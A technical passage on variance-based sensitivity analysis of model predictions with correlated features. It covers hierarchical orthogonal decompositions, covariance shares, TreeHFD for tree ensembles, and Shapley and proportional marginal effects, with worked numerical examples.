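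With two features, the variance of the hierarchical joint component is zero exactly when F is additive on the population, so covariances cannot cancel it the way they can cancel a Möbius term. At a correlation of 0.5, the model x1 + x2 + √6 · x1x2 has a conditional Möbius term of zero, but its hierarchical joint component has a variance of 6 · 0.45 = 2.7, or 26% of the total.

The condition also removes the surplus terms in F = x1 + x2x3, where features 1 and 3 are correlated and feature 2 is independent of both. Conditional masking gives nonzero terms for {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3}. The only nonzero hierarchical components are x1 and x2x3, because x2x3 averages zero when x2 is fixed at any value and when x3 is fixed at any value.

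If the components are unique, none of them involves a feature that the model ignores. A decomposition of F that uses only the other features already satisfies every condition of the full decomposition, so by uniqueness it is the full decomposition. Bénard proves the corresponding result for trees, where the hierarchical components leave out exactly the same features as marginal masking does. Unlike marginal masking, the hierarchical decomposition uses the model's output only on the distribution of real cases, so it needs no predictions for impossible rows.

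### Covariance shares

Because covariances remain, the component variances do not add up to the output variance. The covariance share of a group assigns them by taking the covariance of its component with the whole output:

Cov(f_S, F) = Var(f_S) + Σ Cov(f_S, f_T), summed over all T ≠ S.

The shares sum to Cov(F, F), the output variance. The covariance between two components enters each one's share once, whereas the Möbius term of their union would include it twice. In the linear example, the shares are 4 + 1 = 5 for feature 1, 1 + 1 = 2 for feature 2 and 0 for the pair.

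In 2010, Genyuan Li, Herschel Rabitz and co-workers proposed reporting the two parts of a component's share separately. The structural part is the component's own variance, and the correlative part is the sum of its covariances with the other components. For 2x1 + x2, only the correlative part changes with the correlation between x1 and x2.

| Correlation | Output variance | Structural parts | Correlative part of each feature | Share of feature 1 | Share of feature 2 |
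|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 4 and 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3 | 4 and 1 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| −0.9 | 1.4 | 4 and 1 | −1.8 | 2.2 | −0.8 |

At a correlation of −0.9, feature 2 has a negative share because its contribution x2 tends to be low when the prediction is high.

Owen and Prieur object that negative shares make a poor measure of importance, because a feature the model never uses has a share of zero and so ranks above a used feature whose share is negative. At a correlation of −0.5, the used feature's share is also zero, so the two tie. Splitting the share addresses part of this objection, since at that correlation feature 2 has parts of 1 and −1, while an unused feature has 0 and 0. But the split gives two numbers per feature instead of one ranking, and *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) warns that the choice of split can affect the conclusions.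 Shapley effects are an alternative, and they are never negative under conditional masking.

Nearly identical features create a further problem. Suppose two standard normal features, x1 and x2, have a correlation of 0.9999. The models x1 and 11x1 − 10x2 then give almost the same predictions, with a mean squared difference of 0.02. But the covariance shares of x1 and x2 are 1 and 0 in the first model and about 11 and −10 in the second. Attributions based on hierarchical orthogonality, like those based on marginal masking, are therefore sensitive to differences between models that barely affect their predictions.

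Chastaing and colleagues tested their estimates on the model x1 + x2 + x1x2, with two features drawn from a mixture of an independent and a correlated normal distribution. In 50 simulations of 1,000 cases each, the average shares were 42% and 41% for the features and 17% for the pair. They compared these with "analytical" values of 39%, 39% and 22%, and attributed the gap for the pair to estimation error.

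The gap more likely comes from the reference values, which use x1x2 minus its mean as the joint component. This function is correlated with x1² and x2², so it is not hierarchically orthogonal. Subtracting the combination of x1² and x2² that best predicts it leaves 17% of the output variance. The pair's correct share is therefore at most 17%, which is consistent with the estimates.

Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, also propose separating the effects of the model and the correlations. They apply the classical decomposition to independently sampled features and rescale the resulting variances to sum to the actual output variance. For 2x1 + x2, the variances of 4 and 1 become 5.6 and 1.4. A separate index for dependence measures how far each hierarchical component is from the best approximation of F by functions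 of the same type. For feature 1, the component is 2x1 and the best approximation is 2.5x1, so the index is the variance of 0.5x1, or 0.25. For feature 2, it is 1. The rescaled variances already sum to the output variance of 7, so these indices are not additional shares of it.

### Transforming the features into independent ones

Another approach, described by Thierry Mara and Stefano Tarantola in 2012, keeps the classical decomposition and changes the features. The analyst leaves the first feature as it is and replaces each later one with the part that the features before it do not predict. The model becomes a function of the new features, and if these are independent, its variance splits without covariance terms.

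In the linear example, x2 equals 0.5x1 plus a remainder with variance 0.75. Substituting this into 2x1 + x2 gives 2.5x1 plus the remainder, so feature 1 accounts for 6.25 units of variance and feature 2 for 0.75. If the analyst starts with feature 2 instead, the model becomes 2x2 plus twice the remainder of x1, so feature 2 accounts for 4 units and feature 1 for 3. Feature 1's share of the variance is therefore 89% in the first order and 43% in the second.

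Both answers are valid, because the new features mean different things depending on the order. The first feature in the order keeps the information it shares with the others, while the last has all shared information removed. Three features have six possible orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million. Chastaing and colleagues criticise the method because an analyst needs many of these orders to interpret the results.

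Subtracting linear predictions makes features uncorrelated, but it makes them independent only in special cases, such as when the features are jointly normal. The Rosenblatt transformation is more general. It replaces each feature with its rank, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, among cases that share the values of all earlier features. This rank is uniformly distributed whatever those values are, so the ranks are independent. Computing them requires the full conditional distribution of every feature after the first.

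Bénesse and colleagues use only two orders for each feature, one that puts it first and one that puts it last. The closed and total indices in each order give four numbers per feature. For F = x1x2 with a correlation of 0.5, feature 1 has a closed index of 40% and a total index of 100% when it comes first. Putting it last removes the information x1 contains about x2, and the indices fall to 0% and 60%.

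A feature's closed index can be larger in last place than in first place, although the paper also states that it never is. For 2x1 + x2 at a correlation of −0.5, feature 2 has a closed index of 0 in first place, because the expected value of 2x1 given x2 is −x2, which cancels the x2 term. In last place, its index is 0.75 out of a total variance of 3, or 25%. Removing a feature's correlations therefore does not always reduce its influence.

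### When the components exist and are unique

Hierarchical orthogonality does not always determine the components uniquely. If feature 2 is an exact copy of feature 1, the main effects of the model F = x1 can be either x1 and 0 or 0 and x2. Uniqueness therefore requires a condition on the distribution that excludes such cases.

Chastaing and colleagues prove that the decomposition exists and is unique for every F with finite variance if the features have a joint density p with respect to a product of measures, one for each feature, and a constant M between 0 and 1 satisfies

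p(x) ≥ M · p_S(x_S) · p_{D∖S}(x_{D∖S}) for every subset S,

at almost every x, where M must be greater than 0, and p_S and p_{D∖S} are the densities of the two groups of features. The right-hand side without M is the density that the two groups would have if they were independent. The condition thus requires every combination of values to occur at least a fixed fraction as often as under independence. A density that stays between two positive constants meets it.

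The condition prevents components from cancelling. If δ = 1 − √(1 − M), the mean square of a sum of k hierarchically orthogonal components is at least δ^(k−1) times the sum of their mean squares. Components that sum to zero must therefore all be zero, so the decomposition is unique. With M = 0.75, δ is 0.5, and the mean square of the sum of a two-feature model's four components is at least an eighth of the sum of their mean squares.

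Owen and Prieur object that this condition excludes many common distributions, including normal features with any nonzero correlation. For two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.5, the density at (3, −3) is about one seven-thousandth of its value under independence, and the ratio approaches zero further out in that direction. The condition also fails when ranges of values of two features each occur but never occur together. This rules out a uniform distribution on the triangle x1 ≤ x2, as well as the deliveries after the van ban, which include central deliveries and evening deliveries but no evening deliveries to the centre.

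Chastaing and colleagues note that mixing in some draws with independent features restores the condition. If 1% of cases come from a distribution with the same marginals but independent features, M can be 0.01. But the guarantee is then very weak, because δ is 0.005 and the factor for four components is about one eight-millionth.

Il Idrissi and colleagues replace the density condition with two others. The first is that if an event can be determined exactly from the features in A alone, and also from those in B alone, then the features that A and B share must determine it too. This excludes duplicate features and, more generally, any feature that is a function of others.

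The second condition requires a matrix Δ, with a row and a column for every subset of features, to be positive definite, meaning that v′Δv is positive for every nonzero vector v. The diagonal entries of Δ are 1. The entry for two different subsets A and B is minus the largest correlation between a function of X_A and a function of X_B, after removing everything that depends only on the features A and B share. If v contains the standard deviations of the components, v′Δv is a lower bound on the variance of their sum, so again the components cannot cancel completely.

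For two features, the matrix condition only requires that correlations between functions of one feature and functions of the other stay below some bound less than 1. Two normal features meet it at any correlation strictly between −1 and 1. For three or more features, the condition can be much stricter. If three normal features have pairwise correlations of 0.5, a vector v with 1 in the three single-feature rows and 0 elsewhere gives v′Δv = 3 − 6 · 0.5 = 0, so the matrix is not positive definite.

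| Distribution | Density condition of Chastaing and colleagues | Conditions of Il Idrissi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Independent features | Met | Met |
| Two normal features, correlation 0.5 | Not met | Met |
| Two binary features that are never both 1, with the other three combinations equally likely | Not met | Met |
| Three normal features, all correlations 0.5 | Not met | Not met |
| A feature and its exact copy | Not met | Not met |

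Both sets of conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Bénard gives hierarchically orthogonal components in closed form for a model of six normal features whose correlations are all 0.5, a case that neither theorem covers.

Il Idrissi and colleagues describe the components as projections. The conditional expectation of F given X1 is an orthogonal projection, which gives the function of x1 closest to F. The hierarchical component is an oblique projection, taken parallel to the other components. In the linear example, the orthogonal projection gives 2.5x1 and the oblique one gives 2x1. Inclusion and exclusion still recovers the components from the masked predictions if oblique projections replace the orthogonal ones. Il Idrissi and colleagues prove that conditional masking gives these components for every model only if the features are independent. They also point out that orthogonality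 is a choice, and that other ways of separating a group from its subsets would give other decompositions.

### TreeHFD for tree ensembles

Oblique projections are hard to estimate because, unlike conditional expectations, a simple regression does not produce them. Estimation is easier for tree ensembles because each tree splits the features at a limited number of thresholds and predicts a constant in each resulting region. The components of its decomposition can therefore also be tables of constants.

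Bénard's algorithm, TreeHFD, handles each tree separately. It divides each feature's range into intervals at the tree's thresholds for that feature. For a pair of features, the cells are all combinations of their intervals. Each component is constant within a cell, and the algorithm chooses the constants by minimising a sum of squares with two parts. The first measures how far the components are from adding up to the tree's predictions. The second measures violations of hierarchical orthogonality, which here means that a component must average zero within each cell of any smaller group of its features. Adding the results over all trees gives the components of the ensemble.

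By default, TreeHFD includes only main effects and pairwise interactions, and within each tree it includes only groups of features that appear together along a path. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of cases but can grow exponentially with tree depth, so TreeHFD suits the shallow trees of XGBoost better than the deep trees of random forests, which it has to prune.

The theory assumes that the density lies between two positive constants on a box. Bénard argues that the result extends to distributions with empty regions, because every final region of a tree contains at least one training case. This argument is incomplete because the grid of cells is finer than the tree's own regions, so some cells can be empty. The algorithm gives an empty cell the value of the largest neighbouring cell that has data. Orthogonality is exact within each tree but only approximate for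 the whole ensemble, with an error that depends on how much the density varies inside the cells.

Bénard tested the method on the six correlated normal features mentioned above, with the outcome sin(2πx1) + x1x2 + x3x4 plus noise. Bénard trained an XGBoost model with 100 trees on 5,000 cases and compared the method with TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for trees that also returns pairwise interactions.

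| Mean squared error against the hierarchical components | f_1 | f_2 | f_12 | f_34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeHFD | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

Each of the two interaction components has a variance of 0.45. TreeHFD's error is about 9% of that variance, while TreeSHAP's is 78% and 60%. With a random forest, TreeHFD's errors for the interactions rose to 0.10 and 0.29. TreeHFD's summed error fell from 1.94 with 100 cases to 0.14 with 10,000. TreeSHAP's stayed near 1.2 from 1,000 cases onwards, which suggests that it converges to something other than the hierarchical components. Even so, TreeSHAP's interactions were closer to the hierarchical components than to those from marginal or conditional masking, against which its errors were between 0.60 and 0.82. Bénard has no theoretical explanation for this.

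On nine public data sets, main effects and pairwise interactions left between 0.1% and 3% of the variance of the XGBoost predictions unexplained. In each data set where TreeHFD and TreeSHAP could be compared, the largest correlation between an interaction and one of its main effects was at most 0.07 for TreeHFD and between 0.13 and 0.85 for TreeSHAP.

In one of these data sets, the Californian house prices, the interaction of latitude and longitude made up 4% of the output variance under TreeHFD and 16% under TreeSHAP. In TreeHFD's main effects, prices are lower towards the north and the east, and peak at the longitude of the San Francisco Bay Area. This pattern fits the explanation that offsetting main effects caused the negative joint term reported by Fumagalli and colleagues, but Bénard does not report the covariance needed to confirm or reject it.

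### An exact formula for categorical features

For categorical features, one can write down functions that satisfy hierarchical orthogonality without any search. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, choose one category z_i for each feature i in a group S, excluding the feature's last category, and define

φ_S(x) = Π (1{x_i = z_i} − 1{x_i = last category}) / p_S(x_S), with the product over all i in S.

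Here 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and p_S(x_S) is the probability of the values x_S. The numerator is +1, −1 or 0. Averaging the function over the population multiplies it by p_S(x_S), which cancels the denominator and leaves only the numerator. For any feature in S, one +1 and one −1 then cancel.

In an example with two binary features, (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability 3/8 and (0, 1) and (1, 0) each have probability 1/8, so the features agree with probability 3/4. The joint function is 8/3 where the features agree and −8 where they differ. Its average given either value of feature 1 is (3/4)(8/3) − (1/4)(8) = 0, as required. For F = x1x2, each feature has a main effect of −1/4 at 0 and +1/4 at 1, and the joint component is 1/8 where the features agree and −3/8 where they differ. At (1, 1), the mean of 3/8, the two main effects and the joint component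 sum to the value of F, 3/8 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 1.

The coefficients of the functions solve a system of linear equations with one unknown for each possible combination of categories. If every combination has positive probability, there are exactly as many functions as combinations, and the solution is unique. Ferrere and colleagues put the practical limit for an exact solution at about 10,000 combinations, which 14 binary features exceed.

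When some combinations of feature values never occur, the decomposition has more functions than the data can distinguish. Suppose that two binary features are never both 1 and that the other three combinations are equally likely. The decomposition has a constant, a function for each feature (φ_1 and φ_2) and a function for the pair, but the constant, φ_1 and φ_2 can reproduce any predictions for the three combinations that occur. On those combinations, the function for the pair equals −1 + (4/3)(φ_1 + φ_2). An analyst can therefore describe the same predictions with or without an interaction.

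The same example contradicts the claim by Ferrere and colleagues that their formula is valid for any distribution and preserves hierarchical orthogonality. The joint function takes the values 3, −3 and −3 on the three rows, so its mean is −1 instead of 0, because the +1 needed to complete the cancellation belongs to the missing combination. Only the description without an interaction satisfies the condition here, and it is the unique description that the hierarchical decomposition requires. When combinations are missing, these particular functions fail, but the decomposition itself may still be valid.

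In such cases, Ferrere and colleagues prefer the simplest representation, with as few interactions as possible. For data with r distinct rows, they select r functions that are enough to represent any model on those rows. The decomposition is unique once these functions are selected, but a different selection can give different components.

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, treat the case of binary features. When some combinations of feature values are missing, they fit the coefficients with a regression that penalises large or numerous coefficients, and they acknowledge that no single decomposition is recognised as best. Encoding a categorical feature as several binary ones always leaves some combinations missing, because exactly one of the binary features can be 1 at a time. The categorical formula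 avoids this encoding and the artificial interactions between its binary features.

### An explicit basis for continuous features

The same division by a probability works for continuous features on a bounded range. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* rescales each feature to lie between −1 and 1 and replaces the signs with Legendre polynomials, a standard sequence that begins, up to scaling, with x and 3x² − 1. Each polynomial integrates to zero over the range. Each building block for a group S is a product of one such polynomial per feature, divided by the joint density of X_S. Averaging a building block over the population cancels the density, leaving a product that integrates to zero over any one feature.

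With continuous features there are infinitely many building blocks, so hierarchical orthogonality is not enough. The paper proves that the blocks form a Riesz basis, which means that every function with finite variance has exactly one expansion, and that the size of the coefficients stays within fixed multiples of the size of the function. The proof requires the joint density to lie between two positive constants on the whole box. This condition, like the density condition of Chastaing and colleagues, excludes correlated normal features and distributions with holes.

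To estimate the components, the paper keeps only main effects and, where needed, pairs, and limits the degree of the polynomials. It estimates the densities from the data and fits the coefficients to the model's predictions by least squares. The method works for any model because it uses only the model's predictions, but the number of coefficients grows quickly. With 8 features and polynomials up to degree 5, main effects and pairs require 741 coefficients, including the constant.

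On six data sets and four types of model, the fitted components explained between 85% and 100% of the variance in the predictions. For an XGBoost model of Californian house prices, they explained 86%, whereas TreeHFD explained about 99% for a similar model of the same data. Much of this difference probably arises because the smooth polynomials cannot follow the jumps in a tree's predictions, as TreeHFD's tables can. The unexplained 14% therefore does not measure higher-order interactions.

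The paper reports small deviations from hierarchical orthogonality, all below 0.1, where 0 means exact orthogonality. Many of the values are exactly 0, but most of these come from fits with only main effects, which have no interactions that could be correlated with the main effects. The paper gives no convergence rates for the estimator and leaves open how errors in the estimated densities affect the components.

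## Sharing the variance among single features

A model with ten features has 1,023 non-empty groups of features, each with its own subset variance. Most decisions that follow a sensitivity analysis concern single features, such as which one to measure more precisely or which to drop. Analysts therefore usually summarize these variances with one number per feature, and they want the numbers to add up to the output variance. Closed and total indices do not add up this way. For the model x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 with independent standard normal features, the output variance is 5, but the closed indices sum to 3 and the total indices to 8. Matching the output variance requires a rule for dividing the interactions among the features and, when features are correlated, the covariances too.

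In 2014 Art Owen proposed dividing the variance among features with the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Eunhye Song, Barry Nelson and Jeremy Staum recommended it for correlated features in 2016 and named the results Shapley effects. A 1980 textbook by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold had already used the same rule to divide the explained variance in linear regression among the predictors.

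### Orders of arrival

Start with every feature masked and unmask them one at a time. Each feature receives the rise in subset variance that occurs when it arrives. This rise depends on which features came before, so the Shapley effect φ_i is the average over all d! orders:

φ_i = average of ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S), where S is the set of features that arrive before i.

For feature 1 of the three-feature model, the six orders give:

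| Orders | Features before feature 1 | Rise in subset variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 and 1-3-2 | None | 1 in each |
| 2-1-3 | {2} | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 3-1-2 | {3} | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 2-3-1 and 3-2-1 | {2,3} | 5 − 2 = 3 in each |

The rises sum to 11, so the effect is 11/6.

Möbius terms give the same answer faster. The subset variance of a group is the sum of the Möbius terms of all its subsets, so m(T) enters the running total when the last member of T arrives. Each member of T is last in an equal share of the orders. Therefore

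φ_i = Σ m(T)/|T|, summed over all groups T that contain i.

Feature 1 receives all of the variance of x1, half that of x1x2 and a third that of x1x2x3, for a total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6. Feature 2 receives the same amount. Feature 3 receives 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, and the three effects sum to 5.

This formula also implies that the Shapley effect lies between the closed and total indices when features are independent, because no Möbius term is then negative. The closed index of feature i is m({i}), the total index is the sum of m(T) over all sets T containing i, and the Shapley effect is the same sum with each term divided by |T|. The closed index, Shapley effect and total index are 1, 11/6 and 3 for feature 1, and 1, 4/3 and 2 for feature 3.

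Song, Nelson and Staum proved that the effects are the same whether one starts from total indices or subset variances. The total index of a group is the variance lost by masking that group while every other feature stays unmasked. Starting from total indices therefore reverses every order, which leaves the average unchanged because it covers all orders.

### What the axioms settle

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions:

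- Efficiency: the effects sum to ν(D), here the output variance.
- Symmetry: two features have the same effect if adding either one to any group without them gives the same subset variance.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the subset variance has an effect of zero.
- Additivity: if ν is the sum of two other functions of the groups, each effect is the sum of the effects for those two functions.

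Efficiency and one other condition, which Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) call "balanced contributions" in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, are also enough. Under this condition, within any group, removing feature j reduces feature i's share by as much as removing i reduces j's share.

All these conditions concern ν, so they cannot settle which masking rule to use to compute it. Suppose the model is F = x1, and feature 2 is correlated with feature 1 but unused by the model. Under marginal masking, feature 2 is a dummy and gets a zero share. Under conditional masking, it has a positive subset variance, so the dummy condition does not apply to it.

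No fact about the model requires every ordering of the features to count equally. Herin and colleagues quote Shapley, who described the value as an assessment based on "either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players".

### Effects for correlated features

For F = 2x1 + x2 with standard normal features, each effect is the feature's own subset variance plus half the joint Möbius term.

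| Masking | Correlation | ν({1}) | ν({2}) | m({1,2}) | φ_1 | φ_2 | Output variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 6.25 | 4 | −3.25 | 4.625 | 2.375 | 7 |
| Marginal | −0.9 | 4 | 1 | −3.6 | 2.2 | −0.8 | 1.4 |
| Conditional | −0.9 | 1.21 | 0.64 | −0.45 | 0.985 | 0.415 | 1.4 |

In every additive model, the marginal effects equal the covariance shares from the hierarchical decomposition. This follows from a theorem in *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2016) on dividing the variance of a sum of random variables among its terms. Adding a term to a partial sum raises the variance by the term's own variance plus twice its covariance with each term already there. Any other term is already there in half of the possible orders of adding terms, so each covariance counts once on average.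 The term's average contribution is therefore its covariance with the whole sum.

Their application is an investment portfolio, where a negative share makes sense. If one asset returns X and another returns −2X, with Var(X) = 1, the shares are −1 and 2. The first asset's share of the risk is negative because it hedges the second. Feature 2 likewise offsets feature 1 in the model when their correlation is −0.9. As a measure of importance, however, its share of −0.8 is open to the same objection as a negative covariance share.

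Under conditional masking, each difference ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S) equals Var(F_{S∪i} − F_S). The effect of feature i is an average of these variances, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the feature adds nothing in every order. The identity need not hold under marginal masking, because the change in the prediction can be correlated with the prediction before the change.

Owen and Prieur emphasise that conditional Shapley effects also need no condition on the density of the features, unlike the hierarchical decomposition. In their example, a model predicts a sea turtle's weight from two binary features, whether it is male and whether it is carrying eggs. No male carries eggs. Suppose males, females with eggs and other females are equally common, with predicted weights of 90, 120 and 100 kg. The Shapley effect of carrying eggs is then 66% of the variance, and that of sex is 34%.

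With correlated features, the closed index is no longer always a lower bound on the effect, and the total index is no longer always an upper bound. With only two features, the effect is the average of the two indices, so it still lies between them, but either index can be the larger. For feature 1 at a correlation of 0.5, the closed index is 6.25, the total index is 3 and the effect is 4.625.

With three features, a feature's Shapley effect can exceed both its closed index and its total index, as Iooss and Prieur show for F = x1 + x2x3, where features 1 and 3 are correlated. In the standard normal case with a correlation of 0.7, feature 3 has a closed index of 0.49, a total index of 0.51 and a Shapley effect of 0.58. The closed index is what feature 3 contributes when it is added first, and the total index is what it contributes when it is added last. The Shapley effect is larger than both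 because feature 3 contributes the most, 1.49, when it is added after feature 2 and before feature 1. It then completes the product x2x3 and also helps to predict x1.

A single number per feature also doesn't show why the feature matters. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that Shapley effects cannot distinguish interaction from dependence, and *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* (2026) says they allocate the combined contributions of both. For example, take two models with an output variance of 1. In x1x2 with independent features, each feature is useless without the other, whereas in x1 with feature 2 an exact copy of feature 1, either feature suffices. Both features have a conditional Shapley effect of 1/2 in both models.

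### A formula for linear models with normal features

Owen and Prieur derive the conditional effects of a linear model F = β_1x_1 + … + β_dx_d whose features are jointly normal, provided that no feature is an exact linear function of the others:

φ_j = (1/d) Σ C(d−1, |S|)^(−1) · Cov(x_j, Σ_{k∉S} β_k x_k | X_S)² / Var(x_j | X_S).

The outer sum runs over all groups S without feature j, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of such groups of the same size. This weighting is equivalent to averaging over all orders in which features can be added. Each fraction is the increase in subset variance when x_j is added to S. Once X_S is known, x_j adds only the part that X_S does not predict. The expected output changes linearly with this new part, and the slope is the new part's covariance with the output divided by its variance. The variance of the change is the squared slope times the variance of the new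 part, which gives the fraction.

For feature 2 of 2x1 + x2 at a correlation of 0.5, the covariance with the output is 2, so the first fraction is 4. Given x1, the remaining variance of x2 is 0.75, and its covariance with the rest of the output is also 0.75, so the second fraction is 0.75²/0.75 = 0.75. The average of the two fractions is 2.375.

With two standard normal features, the formula reduces to one that Iooss and Prieur analyse. One can arrange it as

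φ_1 = β_1² + ρβ_1β_2 − ρ²(β_1² − β_2²)/2,

and φ_2 follows by exchanging the coefficients. The first two terms are the marginal effect. The last is a transfer from the feature with the larger coefficient to the other one. At a correlation of 0.5 the transfer is 0.375, which turns the marginal effects of 5 and 2 into 4.625 and 2.375. At −0.9 it is 1.215, enough to lift feature 2 from −0.8 to 0.415. As the correlation approaches 1 or −1, the transfer grows until the two effects are equal.

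### Features with identical information

That equality is an instance of a general result by Owen and Prieur. If two features determine each other exactly, their conditional Shapley effects are equal for any model. Adding either feature to a group gives the same information and therefore the same masked prediction, so both raise the subset variance by the same amount. By the symmetry property of Shapley values, their effects are then equal. For a similar reason, replacing a feature with an invertible function of it, such as its logarithm, leaves all the effects unchanged.

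Owen and Prieur give the extreme example F = 10⁶x1 + x2 with x1 = 10⁶x2. Feature 1 has a coefficient a million times larger than feature 2's and varies a million times more, yet each feature receives half of the variance. They consider this reasonable because F can be written as a function of either feature alone.

The strongest reason to give duplicate features equal effects is that the model's coefficients on them are arbitrary. If x2 is an exact copy of x1, the models x1, x2 and 11x1 − 10x2 all make the same predictions. The conditional effects are 1/2 and 1/2 for all three models, while the marginal effects are 1 and 0 for the first, 0 and 1 for the second, and 11 and −10 for the third. The drawback is that equal effects don't show which of two duplicate sensors the model relies on.

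Equal division also makes a feature's effect depend on how many duplicates of it the data contain. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, point out that p perfectly correlated features each get 1/p of the total effect, so each feature's effect tends to zero as p grows. For example, if F = x1 + x2 and the features are independent standard normals, each has an effect of 1. Adding three copies of x1 to the data reduces the effect of x1 to 0.25 and leaves the effect of x2 at 1, although the model has not changed.

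Merging duplicates into one feature before the analysis avoids this, but it can also change the result. If a model returns x1 and two other features are copies of x1, each of the three features receives 1/3 of the variance. Merging the two copies gives the merged feature 1/2, although the copies received 2/3 together. In an additive model with marginal masking, however, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues' formula implies that a merged group always receives the sum of its members' shares.

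Some statisticians would prefer to drop the averaging. *Feature Importance* (2023) compares Shapley values with leave-one-out importance, the loss of accuracy from refitting without one feature, and concludes that Shapley values are much more complicated and computationally demanding but offer little more. For an ideal model and squared error, leave-one-out importance is the conditional total index. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes the Shapley value as a weighted average of leave-one-out scores over all smaller models that contain the feature. The averaging matters most for duplicate features, because the total index of each copy is zero even if together the copies explain everything.

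Effects approach equality at different rates in different models as the correlation rises. In 2x1 + x2, feature 1's share of the variance falls steadily, from 80% without correlation to 66% at 0.5 and 53% at 0.9. For exp(2x1 + x2), Owen and Prieur's formula gives 68%, 71% and 68% at the same correlations, but 53% at 0.99. Where the share drops this steeply, a small error in the estimated correlation can change the share considerably.

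### Unused features and proportional marginal effects

Shapley effects treat duplicate features equally, but they also give variance to an unused feature that is imperfectly correlated with a used one. Herin and colleagues call this "Shapley's joke". Let F = x1, where x1 and x2 are standard normal with correlation ρ. Feature 2 explains ρ² of the variance if it is added first and nothing if it is added last, so its Shapley effect is ρ²/2. At a correlation of 0.9, it receives 40.5% of the variance.

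A feature with a tiny coefficient can still receive a substantial share of the variance if it is correlated with another feature. In Cho and Joseph's example, the model is x1 + x2 + 0.001x3, where x3 has a correlation of 0.9 with x1 and x2 is independent of both. Feature 3 receives 20.3% of the variance.

This limits what analysts can do with the effects. Iooss and Prieur recommend using them to decide which features to fix at a constant value. An effect near zero is good evidence that a feature can be fixed, because it means that the feature contributes neither through interactions nor through its dependence on other features. Herin and colleagues reply that the method finds only some of the features that could be fixed, so a large effect is not evidence that the model needs the feature.

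Their alternative, proportional marginal effects, also averages over orders of arrival, but it starts from the conditional total indices w(S) = ν(D) − ν(D∖S) and weights the orders unequally. An order's weight is proportional to 1 divided by the product of w over the successive groups that form as features arrive, so orders in which features with small total indices come first count more. The first feature to arrive receives only its own total index, which leaves the shared variance to the stronger features.

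With two features, the rule divides the output variance in proportion to the total indices. For 2x1 + x2 at a correlation of 0.5, these indices are 3 and 0.75. In the order with feature 2 first, which has a weight of 0.8, feature 1 adds 7 − 0.75 = 6.25. In the other order, which has a weight of 0.2, it adds 3. Feature 1 receives the weighted average, 0.8 · 6.25 + 0.2 · 3 = 5.6, and feature 2 receives the remaining 1.4. The shares have a ratio of 4 to 1, the same as the squared coefficients, at every correlation strictly between −1 and 1.

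In the model F = x1, feature 2 has a total index of zero, so the proportional effects are 1 and 0. Herin and colleagues prove more generally that if no feature is a function of the others, the features the model can do without receive zero and all the rest receive a positive share. In Cho and Joseph's example, the share of feature 3 falls from 20.3% to 0.00005%.

Herin and colleagues also compare the two methods on a model of a robot arm with four segments, whose inputs are four strongly correlated lengths and four strongly correlated angles. In a sample of 2,000 cases, the length of the first segment received 35% of the variance under the Shapley method and 48% under the proportional method, while the length of the third segment fell from fourth place to seventh. The model uses all eight inputs, so this test shows that the proportional method separates correlated features more sharply, but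 not that it ranks them better.

The proportional effects separate features more sharply than the Shapley effects, but they are less stable. Suppose that two features have a correlation of 0.9999. The models x1 and 11x1 − 10x2 then make almost the same predictions, and in both models the Shapley effects are about 50% for each feature. The proportional effects are 100% and 0% for the first model but 55% and 45% for the second, because they depend on the ratio of two total indices that are both close to zero. If the features become exact copies, both indices are zero and the proportional method also assigns half to each. For the model x1, the share of the unused copy therefore jumps from 0% to 50% when the correlation reaches 1.

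The method also changes results that were not in dispute. For F = x1 + x1x2 with independent standard normal features, the main effect of x1 and the interaction each have variance 1. Shapley effects divide the interaction variance equally, giving 1.5 and 0.5. The total indices are 2 and 1, and splitting the total variance of 2 in that ratio gives proportional effects of 4/3 and 2/3. Feature 2 has no main effect, so it receives two thirds of the interaction variance.

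Herin and colleagues acknowledge that the method is computationally demanding, because it needs all 2^d − 1 total indices, and that their tests were limited. Cho and Joseph add that it assumes an output without noise, whereas in a finite noisy sample the estimated total index of an unused feature is rarely exactly zero. They therefore first select the features that appear to matter and divide the variance only among those. They prove that leaving out features the model can do without does not change the proportional effects of the others, provided there is a single smallest set of sufficient features. This condition fails when some of the features the model needs have exact copies.

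Herin and colleagues recommend reading both measures together. A feature with a large Shapley effect and a proportional effect of zero carries information about the output only through its dependence on other features.

### Averaging local Shapley values

Many analysts rank features by averaging Shapley values computed for single predictions. Whether this gives the Shapley effects depends on what they average.

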